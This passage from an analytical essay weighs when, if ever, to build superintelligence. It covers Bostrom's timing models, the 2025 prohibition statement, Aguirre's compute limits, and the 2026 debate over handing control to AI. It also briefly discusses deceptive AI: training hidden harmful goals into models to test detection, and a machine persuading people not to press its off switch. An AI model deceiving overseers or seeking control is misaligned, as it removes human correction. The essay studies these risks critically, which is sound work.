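Many people care less about a benefit the further away it is. Bostrom allows for this with a *discount rate*, usually 3 per cent a year. At that rate, by his formulas, the long life after a launch is worth about 33 undiscounted years and an ordinary remaining life about 18. This lowers the limit in the now-or-never case from 97 to 44 per cent.

Doubts about life extension then matter much more. With the same discount rate and only a one-in-ten chance that a successful launch extends lives, the limit is about 7 per cent. Someone who quotes the 97 per cent is therefore assuming that people today value a year of life in the thirty-fifth century as much as next year.

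Discounting doesn't always favour waiting. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, an impatient person wants it to start soon. If that life would be twice as good, the limit rises from 44 to 72 per cent.

Bostrom also accounts for people's caution about gambling with their lives. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately, even though they would get the same number of years on average as by not tossing it. He models this by making each extra year worth slightly less than the one before, and takes the size of the effect from health economics studies. Those studies presumably covered lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows how people would feel about their thousandth year.

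With all three adjustments, which make the model more cautious, the best wait is 8.4 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. At launch, people would still be accepting a chance of just over 20 per cent of killing everyone on earth.

### Hurrying first and pausing later

In his earlier models, Bostrom assumes that someone could launch superintelligence today and that safety research goes at a steady pace. He drops both assumptions in the later models. Until a suitable system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so he expects rapid progress at first, followed by diminishing returns.

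In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system is ready, then at 25 per cent for a year, at 5 or 10 per cent for five years, and at 2 per cent after that. A pause of 1.3 years starting when the system is ready would nearly halve the risk. Research before then that cut the risk by 5 per cent a year would need more than 12 years to achieve the same reduction.

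The best plan in many of these scenarios is therefore to develop the system quickly and pause before using it widely, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally take 20 years to build, the risk is 50 per cent and early research lowers that risk by 5 per cent a year. If people could speed up development as much as they liked, the best plan in the model would be to build the system at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch it almost 19 years ahead of schedule.

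These rates are Bostrom's assumptions, and the advice depends on them. They fit Amodei's view that 2023 was too early for a slowdown. But a plan to hurry and then pause is dangerous if people hurry and never pause, and the competition that makes companies hurry also makes pausing harder. Bostrom admits that the leading developers are only months apart, so a leader that pauses alone can't pause for long.

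He also adds safety tests to the model. Nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, but a more dangerous system is more likely to fail each test. The best policy is to launch early if it keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. The tests can identify a terrible system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

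Bostrom most favors a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead, because it needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. Anthropic's six weeks are a small example. He is warier of a government moratorium, which might exempt the armed forces and so move AI research into secret military projects. An international ban could prevent that, but countries might cheat, and strict enforcement might lead towards a worldwide police state. The ban could also become permanent if the people in charge kept putting off its end, which he compares to a swimmer who always means to get into cold water but keeps delaying.

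He lists more than a dozen such dangers and only a couple of benefits, such as more money for safety research. He gives no probabilities for these, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### The old, the ill and the young

People with little time left have the most to lose from waiting. Bostrom gives no separate dates for them, but his formula makes it easy to see how far they might disagree with everyone else. If the risk is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, a person's remaining life expectancy gives these waits:

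| Years left without superintelligence | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 5 | Launch now |
| 10 | 4 months |
| 40 | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 12.7 years |

The last row probably understates how long the young should want to wait. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will give everyone. If all she wants from superintelligence is a longer life, she loses almost nothing by waiting another year. She should want researchers to keep making it safer until her risk of dying starts to climb, which could take decades.

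Bostrom thinks a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner. The sick and the old can't wait for better odds, and people whose lives are miserable have less to lose. People in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich ones, even though they are younger on average.

This depends on who counts as badly off. Some people think that dying at 30 is a tragedy but that someone who has reached 70 has had a full life. On that view the young have the strongest claim, and the best date is much later. Bostrom replies that people undervalue extra years in old age because they imagine years of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, most of whom would give up no more than one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

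That study shows that old people value staying alive, but it fits poorly with his assumption that life after a launch would be twice as good. If a patient won't give up more than one month in twelve to be perfectly healthy, perfect health would make a year at most about 9 per cent better for her. Superintelligence would have to provide the rest of the improvement in ways other than better health.

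Older people also do not always want what is best for them according to the model. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he turns 65.

### Children and future generations

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also criticized the paper in *AI #156 Part 2*, listing it under the heading "A Very Bad Paper" and calling it "highly disappointing". The fullest argument was on the online forum LessWrong, where Bostrom answered several critics in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

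Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that people alive now want more than long and pleasant lives. For example, they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait, but concern for elderly parents is a reason to hurry. He agreed that the wish for the world to continue needs a separate analysis, which he has not done.

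The model counts only years of life, which leaves out a lot even for someone who cares only about existing people. A couple who expect to die in 40 years may have spent half their lives building up a farm for their grandchildren. If AI kills everyone, they lose their remaining years and also the point of much that they have already done.

Another commenter went further and compared the view to that of a man who would kill anyone to avoid dying. He added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality. He has a point on the simple model. If a medieval alchemist had offered a potion with a 4 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 96 per cent chance of killing them all, people should have drunk it, even though nobody now alive would then have been born.

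Bostrom answered that governments already come closer to serving their present citizens than to counting all possible future people equally. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", in which a person gives several ethical theories a share of the votes.

If future lives are added to the same sum as present ones, they outweigh everything else unless they count for almost nothing. Giving them a fixed share of the votes in the parliament could lengthen the delay but not make it endless. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considered humanity as a whole and found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational, which is far below what Bostrom's model allows. Binder also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks than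 humanity should.

### Medicine without superintelligence

The medical case against delay assumes that the cures depend on superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that if less powerful AI could slow ageing, people could live longer while they waited for safer machines. He imagines a case in which medicine cuts age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. People could then put off launching superintelligence for 50 years and face less risk of dying in that time than they now face in ten.

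Bostrom tests the idea by assuming that the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the system is ready, before anyone launches it. In one scenario with an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Halving the discount rate to 1.5 per cent lengthens it to 14.9 years.

A commenter complained that Bostrom models safety progress in eight scenarios but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. Bostrom doubts it will come quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. But the same is true of treatments that a superintelligence invents, and in his model the death rate drops on the day of the launch. After a real launch, the treatments would arrive too late for many of the very old and very ill people whose interests he uses to argue for haste.

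Ordinary medical progress is slow by comparison. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that life expectancy had been rising by 0.338 years per year, and attributes about 56 per cent of the rise to science. A year of science therefore adds roughly ten weeks to life expectancy. People would lose roughly that much if a restriction stopped all research for a year, but no serious proposal would do that.

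A restriction on AI would lead to fewer deaths if it let more medical research continue. The limits proposed in *Keep the Future Human*, for example, are meant to allow specialised medical AI. If such AI can do most of what Bostrom hopes for, his argument gives little reason to oppose those limits. If only superintelligence can do it, a permanent ban on superintelligence would mean that everyone now alive will die of old age, if nothing kills them sooner, and the ban's supporters should say so openly.

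### Gambling with other people's lives

The worst outcome in Bostrom's analysis is that everyone dies. Several commenters thought worse ones were possible, such as a few powerful people using obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch could leave people wishing they were dead, the acceptable risk would be lower than in any of his tables.

In his arithmetic, Bostrom also ignores how the deaths are distributed. He says in a footnote that the chance of catastrophe can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the simple model, it would then be an improvement to kill 97 per cent of people today so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would call this mass murder. A shared risk is less unfair, since nobody picks the victims, but the example shows that a higher average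 is not enough to justify a launch.

Kulveit worried that people would quote the paper as vague support for acceleration and forget its qualifications. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in *Import AI 445* (2026) under the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", but added that a pause might make sense at the very end.

Kulveit also complained that the paper gives the patient's decision to a planner. Bostrom answered that the patient in his comparison still decides, and that knowing the odds helps her regardless of who should make the decision about AI. He expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither ideal nor especially legitimate. But a heart patient who agrees to surgery risks only her own life, while an AI launch would expose everyone to the risk at once, including the 20-year-old who had good reason to wait.

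## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence: the case for precaution

Under Bostrom's model, launching superintelligence can be the best choice even when there is still a one-in-five chance that it will kill everyone. The signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* want far more assurance than that. They want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence at least until most scientists agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, released the statement on 22 October 2025.

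This applies the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved that a serious harm will occur. Some forms of the principle are much easier to defend than others.

### What the signatories ask for

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research led to today's AI, but also Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists five Nobel laureates, several religious leaders and Prince Harry.

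The number of signatures is uncertain. The statement's site gave 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute gave 134,015 in a list of its open letters. It isn't clear why the figures differ.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the call, said it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, since a company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator is satisfied with it, and people don't call this a ban on medicine. But the company can first test the medicine on a few volunteers. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Russell fears, testing it could cause a disaster, which is presumably why the signatories want to prohibit development and not just sale. They also rule out lifting the prohibition before both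 conditions are met, but don't promise to lift it once they are.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 goes further. It would prohibit superintelligence permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It also defines superintelligence much more broadly. The statement concerns AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which some existing systems arguably do already. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which could wrong the system if it were a moral patient.

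Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, also wants a worldwide prohibition. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti claims that merely slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat. That is too strong if researchers can use the time to make superintelligence safer. The statement's first condition for lifting the prohibition, broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely, makes little sense unless such progress is possible.

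### What a ban could consist of

The signatories do not explain how governments would recognise superintelligence or stop anyone from building it. Anthony Aguirre (2024), a physicist and the institute's executive director, proposes a method in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. He argues for a limit on the computation used to train and run any one neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI. He prefers to limit computation because officials can count it with little ambiguity, whereas capability is hard to define. More computation has also reliably produced more capable models.

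Aguirre cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and in 2024 he wanted to cap training at roughly that level. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his later essay *Keep the Future Human*, sets the starting limit at 10²⁷ operations, about fifty times GPT-4's total, and adds a limit of 10²⁰ operations a second on running a system. By his earlier estimate, a system like GPT-4 needs at most 10¹⁶ operations a second to process text as fast as a person does, so a system at the new limit could process text as fast as ten thousand people. Governments could adjust both limits and would probably have to.

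Aguirre admits that computation is only a rough guide to danger. Better algorithms may produce the same capability with less computation, and a group of permitted systems might be superintelligent when connected. As chips improve, a fixed limit would apply to smaller and smaller clusters of machines, and eventually perhaps to single chips.

Aguirre would enforce the limits with security features like those in mobile phones. A chip could report its location, refuse to connect to chips not on an approved list, or stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. He thinks regulators could do this without seeing anyone's data. But whoever issues the licences could also switch off a rival's computers, which is the kind of power Sutton fears.

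For systems below the limits, Aguirre relies on liability and licensing. Developers would be liable for any harm done by a system that combined high capability, generality and autonomy, even if they had not been careless, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A system that lacked one of these properties, such as a self-driving car, which is autonomous but can do little except drive, could qualify for ordinary liability. To get a licence for the most powerful systems, developers would have to show that the systems were safe before building them.

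Aguirre does not insist that his limits last forever. He writes that people might later decide to build more capable AI that they can control. They might even let machines run the world, if they became convinced that machines would do it better and treat us well. He would permit that handover only after careful study and a worldwide discussion.

### Weak and strong precaution

Governments agreed on a weak form of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They may still consider what a measure would cost. This form of the principle easily justifies audits of AI companies. It could also justify a prohibition, but only if someone showed that the prohibition was cost-effective.

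Scientists and activists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 adopted a strong form of the precautionary principle. They held that people *should* take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and that those who want to carry it out must bear the burden of proof. The statement on superintelligence is similarly strong, because it calls for prohibiting development until there is a consensus that it will be safe. But it is much narrower than the Wingspread rule, because it applies to only one technology.

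In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong precaution, which is that it forbids action and inaction alike. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until it is proved safe protects patients from side effects, but some of them may die of the disease it would have treated. A government that closes nuclear power stations may burn more coal. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice new and vivid dangers more readily than familiar ones.

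Prohibiting superintelligence has risks too. People may die of diseases it would have cured, or in a pandemic or nuclear war it would have prevented. Someone who defends the prohibition only on the grounds that superintelligence might do terrible harm has no answer to Sunstein, because the prohibition might do terrible harm too.

But Sunstein accepts a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes, especially when nobody can assign reliable probabilities to them, as long as regulators consider the cost of precautions and the new dangers they create. He also thinks it can be worth paying to avoid an irreversible loss. To use this reasoning, supporters of the prohibition need to show that the dangers of developing superintelligence differ from those of prohibiting it in severity, in how reliably their probabilities can be estimated, or in reversibility.

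### The value of being able to decide later

Aguirre thinks waiting differs from rushing because people can still build superintelligence later if they wait, but may not get another chance if they rush. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied the idea to wild land, which a developer can still build on next year but cannot easily restore after building. If people might learn something important in the meantime, they have a reason to wait even when building now looks worthwhile.

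Aguirre adds that "almost everyone" will still get to enjoy the benefits after a wait. People who die in the meantime won't, so the delay is also irreversible for them.

An example with invented numbers shows how far option value supports the signatories. Let a world without superintelligence count as 0. A successful launch is worth G, a disastrous one costs L, and the chance of disaster is q. If people wait, there is a chance s that research will tell them for certain whether a launch would be disastrous. Leaving out the cost of the delay itself, three policies have these expected values:

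- launch now: (1 − q)G − qL
- wait, then launch unless research has shown that it would be disastrous: (1 − q)G − qL + sqL
- wait, then launch only if research has shown that it would be safe: s(1 − q)G

Waiting adds sqL to the value of the second policy. This is 0 if waiting teaches people nothing, and very small if they could reverse a bad launch cheaply. The third policy is closest to what the signatories want. With G = 100, a 10 per cent chance of disaster and a 50 per cent chance that research settles the matter, the results are:

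| Policy | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 80 | −10 |
| Wait, then launch unless shown to be disastrous | 85 | 40 |
| Wait, then launch only if shown to be safe | 45 | 45 |

In both columns, waiting for a while is better than launching at once. But insisting on proof is the best policy only in the second column, where launching without knowing the answer is a bad bet. So option value alone justifies a pause, but not a ban that lasts until scientists agree. To justify such a ban, the signatories also need to show that people have much more to lose from a disaster than to gain from success.

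Whether they do depends largely on how good life would be without superintelligence. If humans could flourish for millions of years without it, a disaster would destroy that future, so L is enormous. In Bostrom's person-affecting model, people lose only their own remaining years in a disaster, so L is small compared with G. L is also small for a successionist who thinks humans will never achieve much on their own.

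A handover that people regretted but could not reverse would also count as a disaster in this example, even if everybody survived.

### Jonas and the permanence of human life

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave a reason for caution that doesn't depend on comparing gains with losses. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that older ethics dealt mostly with people close to one another in space and time, because human action could not reach much further. Because technology could now end human life altogether, he proposed a new rule that the effects of an action must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

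Jonas thought a person may gamble with her own life, but nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity. He made an exception only for gambles to escape something even worse, not for gambles on a better life, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. When the stakes are this high, he wanted decision-makers to give more weight to predictions of doom than to predictions of bliss.

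Replacement breaks Jonas's rule even if the machines are happy. A handover might break it too, because "genuine" human life has to be more than survival, and people kept by machines as contented pets would probably not qualify. Jonas also had doubts about abolishing ageing, the main benefit in Bostrom's calculation. He worried that a world in which people rarely died would have little room for children, who see things for the first time.

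Barnett would ask why it has to be *human* life. Jonas answered that humans are the only beings we know of who can take responsibility for anything, and that our first responsibility is to make sure such beings continue to exist. He said we owe this to the idea of humanity, not to particular future people, so the obligation holds even though our choices affect who will be born. But if machines could take responsibility, they would seem to meet Jonas's requirement, because the world would still contain responsible beings after humans had gone.

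Jonas probably wouldn't have accepted such a machine. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he argued that a living thing has purposes of its own because it must keep taking in food to survive, so its existence matters to it. A homing torpedo has no such need and does not care whether it hits the ship. This reasoning is less convincing now that engineers can build machines with something like needs. The agents in the simulated market had to earn money to survive, and it would be odd to conclude that they cared. But if that need isn't enough to make a machine care, the need to eat may not be what makes an animal care either.

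Jonas's rule would allow people to build superintelligence if they had good reason to believe that human life would continue and remain worth calling human, so it does not require a permanent ban.

### Bans that last too long or cover too little

The prohibition might never end, because the signatories set no deadline. The moratorium on commercial whaling is a discouraging precedent. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to reduce commercial catches to zero within a few years, and promised to review the decision by 1990. Its scientists then developed a cautious method for setting catch limits, which the commission accepted in 1994. The moratorium is still in force, partly because many member countries have come to oppose whaling altogether. Whalers could fairly say that the pause has become a ban, though many people welcome that.

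In the whaling case, as with the statement on superintelligence, the scientists largely did their part but political support never came. In the example where a disaster means a loss of 100, a chance of about 6 per cent that a pause becomes permanent is enough to cancel the benefit of waiting. Legislators could reduce this danger by requiring a vote every few years to renew the prohibition. But then it might lapse before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely, which the signatories want to prevent.

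Norway never accepted the whaling moratorium, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling. Critics of the statement expect some countries to reject or abandon a ban on superintelligence too. The futurist Giulio Prisco, who attacked the statement in Mindplex, predicts that a Western ban would leave superintelligence to China, rogue states such as North Korea, and criminals.

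Aguirre agrees that developers can usually avoid a local prohibition by moving elsewhere, so he wants an international one. He thinks the United States and China would each have to decide that superintelligence is not in its interest, and then agree on ways to check each other's compliance.

Prisco concludes that the only protection against a bad superintelligence is a good one. But if developers knew how to build a reliably good superintelligence, they would already have met much of the statement's first condition. Otherwise, the machine they build for protection could be as dangerous as the one it is meant to protect against.

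### The comparison with electricity

Some opponents say pausing AI now would be like pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was only one technology, but many later ones depended on it. If AI becomes able to do most human work, it could produce nearly all economic growth, and people who say they welcome every technology except AI would be opposing almost all progress.

This is a fair warning about lost benefits, and it applies to some restrictions much more than others. The statement's signatories would let companies keep improving AI that falls short of superintelligence, and such AI could still do a great deal of work. A cap on computing power could hold back more, including robots, because developers train them on the same kinds of chips.

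However, people could turn electricity off, as New York did after a live wire killed a lineman above a crowded Manhattan street in 1889. The city cut down dangerous overhead cables, which left many streets dark for weeks, but it still became one of the most brightly lit cities in the world. Early users could learn from accidents because each one killed only a few people and left everyone else free to change the rules. Waiting has little option value for a technology like that, so it made sense to build first and regulate later.

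The same opponents also compare the end of the human species to the end of the hunter-gatherers' world when farming spread. To a tribe that farmers displaced, this must have seemed like the end of everything, yet most people today are glad that farming won. Those people are mostly descended from farmers, though, and their gladness doesn't show that the tribe had no right to defend itself or would have been foolish to try.

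### What would count as scientific consensus

A March 2026 declaration in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* repeats the two conditions with a small change. It requires a consensus that superintelligence *can* be developed safely, whereas the 2025 statement requires a consensus that it *will* be. The 2025 wording is much more demanding, because a safe method does no good if developers don't use it.

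To show that superintelligence can be safe, researchers would need methods that predict how a new model will behave before anyone builds it, and that stay accurate as models become more capable. They would also need a way to detect when a model is deceiving them. To test this, one team could secretly train harmful goals into some models, and a second team could try to identify those models. If the second team often failed, nobody should trust its judgment about whether a superintelligence is safe.

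Mathematical proof could provide stronger evidence. Keep the Future Human describes efforts to write programs that provably have a certain property, such as allowing a human to shut them down. At present this works for quite short programs and simple properties. A proof also covers only what people thought to specify. For example, a proof that an off switch works might not rule out the machine persuading people not to press it.

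To show that superintelligence *will* be safe, inspectors would also have to confirm that developers follow the safe methods, protect their models from theft and report accidents. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's internal systems suggest that even a leading company would not easily pass such an inspection. There would also have to be a way to stop a less careful company from going ahead on its own.

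Somebody would then have to decide whether scientists agreed. An international panel could do this, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses climate research. It should not require unanimity, because a few scientists will always dissent. It should also be careful about members who work for AI companies, since they may make a lot of money if the panel finds that scientists agree.

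All the evidence would come from systems weaker than a superintelligence, and a method that works on those might fail on a superintelligence. The panel could let developers increase capability in small steps and stop them whenever a prediction failed. But each step would bring them closer to what the statement prohibits, so governments would need a clear rule about where to stop.

Aguirre also gives a reason to think that "safely" and "controllably" conflict. If the owner of a superintelligence ordered it to create a plague, an obedient machine would do it, and a machine that refused would not be fully under the owner's control. A partial solution is to build a machine that refuses to do serious harm but always lets a legitimate authority switch it off. Aguirre doubts that people could control a superintelligence at all. If he is right, the first condition can't be met, and a conditional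 ban would in practice be permanent.

### Prisco's cosmic duty

Prisco would object to the prohibition even if every country obeyed it. In 2023 he wrote *Let our mind children grow into their cosmic destiny* in Turing Church to oppose the institute's earlier call for a six-month pause. Borrowing Moravec's phrase, he calls today's AIs "our mind children in embryo" and believes we must help them spread intelligence and meaning among the stars. He expects biological humans to be gone in a few million years but hopes that humans and machines will merge, so that we survive in our successors. In Mindplex, he says this philosophy makes it "mandatory" for people like him to oppose any ban on superintelligence research.

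Prisco's duty clearly conflicts with a permanent ban, but it is much less clear why it should rule out a temporary one. If the mind children have millions of years ahead of them, waiting 50 years would hardly matter, and delivering an embryo too early does not help it. Prisco also has his own reason to wait. He thinks a person must have consciousness and free will, and he used to believe that ordinary digital computers could not have free will, though he is now "more open to the possibility". Someone who is still unsure whether the machines would be persons should want to find out before leaving the stars to them.

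Prisco could reply that he objects to the statement's conditions rather than the delay. He expects the mind children to become "God-like beings", and it is hard to imagine such beings taking orders from humans. If "controllably" means that humans must stay in control forever, the statement rules out the future he wants. If it means only that humans must be in control while they build superintelligence and decide what to do with it, they could later set the machines free. The signatories don't say which they mean, and some of them would surely never agree to give up control.

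Public support is a bigger obstacle for Prisco. If creating our successors is a duty, it remains one even if most people dislike the idea, so a ban that lasts until they change their minds could stop humanity from ever fulfilling it. But Prisco would have to show that this duty binds people who don't believe in it and whose lives the attempt would put at risk. He says little in its defence except that it is our destiny. He also writes that his group is not powerful, but that "if every voice must be counted, then ours must also be counted". That is reasonable, but it also means counting people who would vote for the ban.

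## The 2026 dispute over handing control to AI: the case for democratic control

Prisco wants his voice to count alongside everyone else's. In November 2026, writers and AI executives began to argue publicly about a future in which people have given a machine lasting control over their affairs, so that nobody's voice counts for much. They call support for such a handover *handoverism*, and also use the word for the mere expectation that it will happen. They are arguing about a voluntary handover, not a robot uprising. In *AI*, an article on how the word spread, Parekh (2026) writes that humanity would hand over control "gently, and by choice".

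Supporters of a handover expect humans to survive it, and some favour it because they think the likely alternative is that everyone dies.

### What Teslo heard in San Francisco

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), the essay that popularised the term. In it, she recalls a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. He told her that once superintelligence exists, he could see no outcome for humanity except living under its permanent rule. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than the one he feared most, that everyone dies.

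Teslo separates people like him from those who would accept the end of humanity, such as the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who suggests that creating our successors might be our purpose. Teslo has little to say to the second group and objects instead to the hopeful scenario, in which people live in comfort but no longer decide where their civilisation is going. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it.

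Her clearest example comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. In the version he calls "God", people build a godlike AI, become convinced that it is fully aligned, and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Other versions sound milder, such as the "Night Watchman" in a list in Parekh. Political philosophers use that term for a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. Under such a machine, people might still make most decisions, but they probably could not choose to remove it.

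Nobody knows how common these views are. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, and that support is higher inside the AI companies. Teslo describes conversations rather than a survey, so her figure is best treated as an impression. It is also unclear whether the figure should include the man from the laboratory, who expects a handover but would prefer something else.

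### The argument between the companies

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, had warned that autumn of a "silent consensus" that humans will lose their primacy. In the scenario described earlier, competition pushes companies to delegate decisions to AI one at a time, and humans can lose power without anyone wanting them to. Ball says he despises this prospect but thinks many people accept it because they can't picture an alternative.

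In a post reported by Common Dreams, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also argued that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He wanted the industry to leave its "default path" and build technology that gives everyone more power over their own life. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with most of this but pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down, or that the government should make it do so.

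On 25 November, Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios's unnamed sources described a consensus among some employees associated with chief executive Dario Amodei that humans will and should safely hand over authority to AI rather than fight to keep it. Anthropic disputed this and said it trains its AI, Claude, to preserve human control.

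Axios also pointed to Amodei's own words. HeadTopics' Japanese summary, *Anthropic founder rebuts Axios report on AI governance*, mentions favourable remarks he made in February about entrusting AI with important decisions affecting lives and safety, and a 2024 essay in which he raised the possibility that superintelligent AI might one day distribute economic resources. This is thin evidence, because a hospital can let software decide which ambulance to send and still answer to a human board, and raising a possibility is not the same as recommending it.

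Amodei called the claim about him "absurd". He wrote that defenders of autocracy have said for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but even if they were right, he thinks people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. NDTV Profit quotes him as saying that the same argument applies "word for word against governance by AI". According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they talk about human agency while selling ever more automation.

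Connor Williams doesn't believe the denial. He thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Handover is unpopular, so all the companies have a motive to reject it in public, whatever their staff think. Yeni Şafak adds that Anthropic's competitors privately worry that talk of ceding control will increase political opposition to the industry. But Amodei's argument doesn't depend on whether he is sincere.

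Amodei thinks that no single decision-maker should settle how much AI may do without human involvement, and that governments, companies and individuals should each decide some cases. This leaves a gap, because in Ball's scenario humans lose control through separate decisions of this kind. Someone would therefore need the power to look at all the decisions together and forbid the next one, and in a democracy that would normally be the legislature.

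### "Not a plan"

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also opposes a handover, but was unimpressed by the executives who disowned it. "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan," he wrote in *AI #197*. He expects very strong pressure towards a handover once superintelligence exists, and thinks every known alternative looks even worse in some way. He concludes that if nobody has a good plan even for a superintelligence that shares our values, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one.

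He is right that an executive loses nothing by disavowing a handover to AI. A company that promises human control ought to say which people could overrule the machine, on what matters, and how they would know if it disobeyed. OpenAI's promise not to build superintelligence if that means giving up human control is closer to a plan, though its leaders haven't said what would convince them to stop.

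The lack of a plan today doesn't prove there will never be one, so Mowshowitz's objection supports waiting more strongly than it supports a permanent ban. The objection also counts against the view of the man in Teslo's essay, who sees a handover as the only option because he assumes somebody will build superintelligence soon. Voters might prefer to decide first whether that happens.

### Consent to risk

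If a technology might kill people, they should have a say in whether anyone builds it. In a second essay, *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) notes that Anthropic's head of alignment has put the chance of human extinction above 10 per cent. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public living near a dangerous plant. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over 20 years would still be about 50 times that limit.

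Most of the people exposed to this risk have had no contact with those creating it. Teslo describes an interview in which Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, said calmly that AI would leave nearly everyone permanently unemployable and that people should be angry with him. He explained why their anger didn't worry him: "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people."

Laws passed by a legislature are the nearest thing to consent that a large society can manage. A developer could rightly reply that nobody asks for everyone's consent before doing something risky, and that there would be no cars if every pedestrian endangered by drivers had a veto. But parliaments have voted on who may drive, how fast and with what insurance, and most of the people at risk also benefit from driving or riding in cars. No legislature has voted to accept a one-in-ten chance of extinction in return for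 superintelligence.

American voters have had some say, but very little. They elected a president who rejects a slowdown, and elected officials are entitled to make unpopular decisions. But the 2024 election was hardly about superintelligence, and 67 per cent of American adults now disapprove of how Donald Trump is handling AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). People in other countries had no vote in that election.

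### Good rule without permission

The argument from risk doesn't apply to a successful handover, which would kill nobody. But even if a machine took over and governed very well, many people would still think it had wronged us, as a doctor wrongs a competent patient by operating after she has refused, even if the operation goes well.

The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), imagined someone answering a would-be ruler who does know best: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing the right answer is a reason for others to listen, but it does not entitle anyone to command them. Ball similarly argues that a person doesn't forfeit citizenship just because his neighbour has better judgment.

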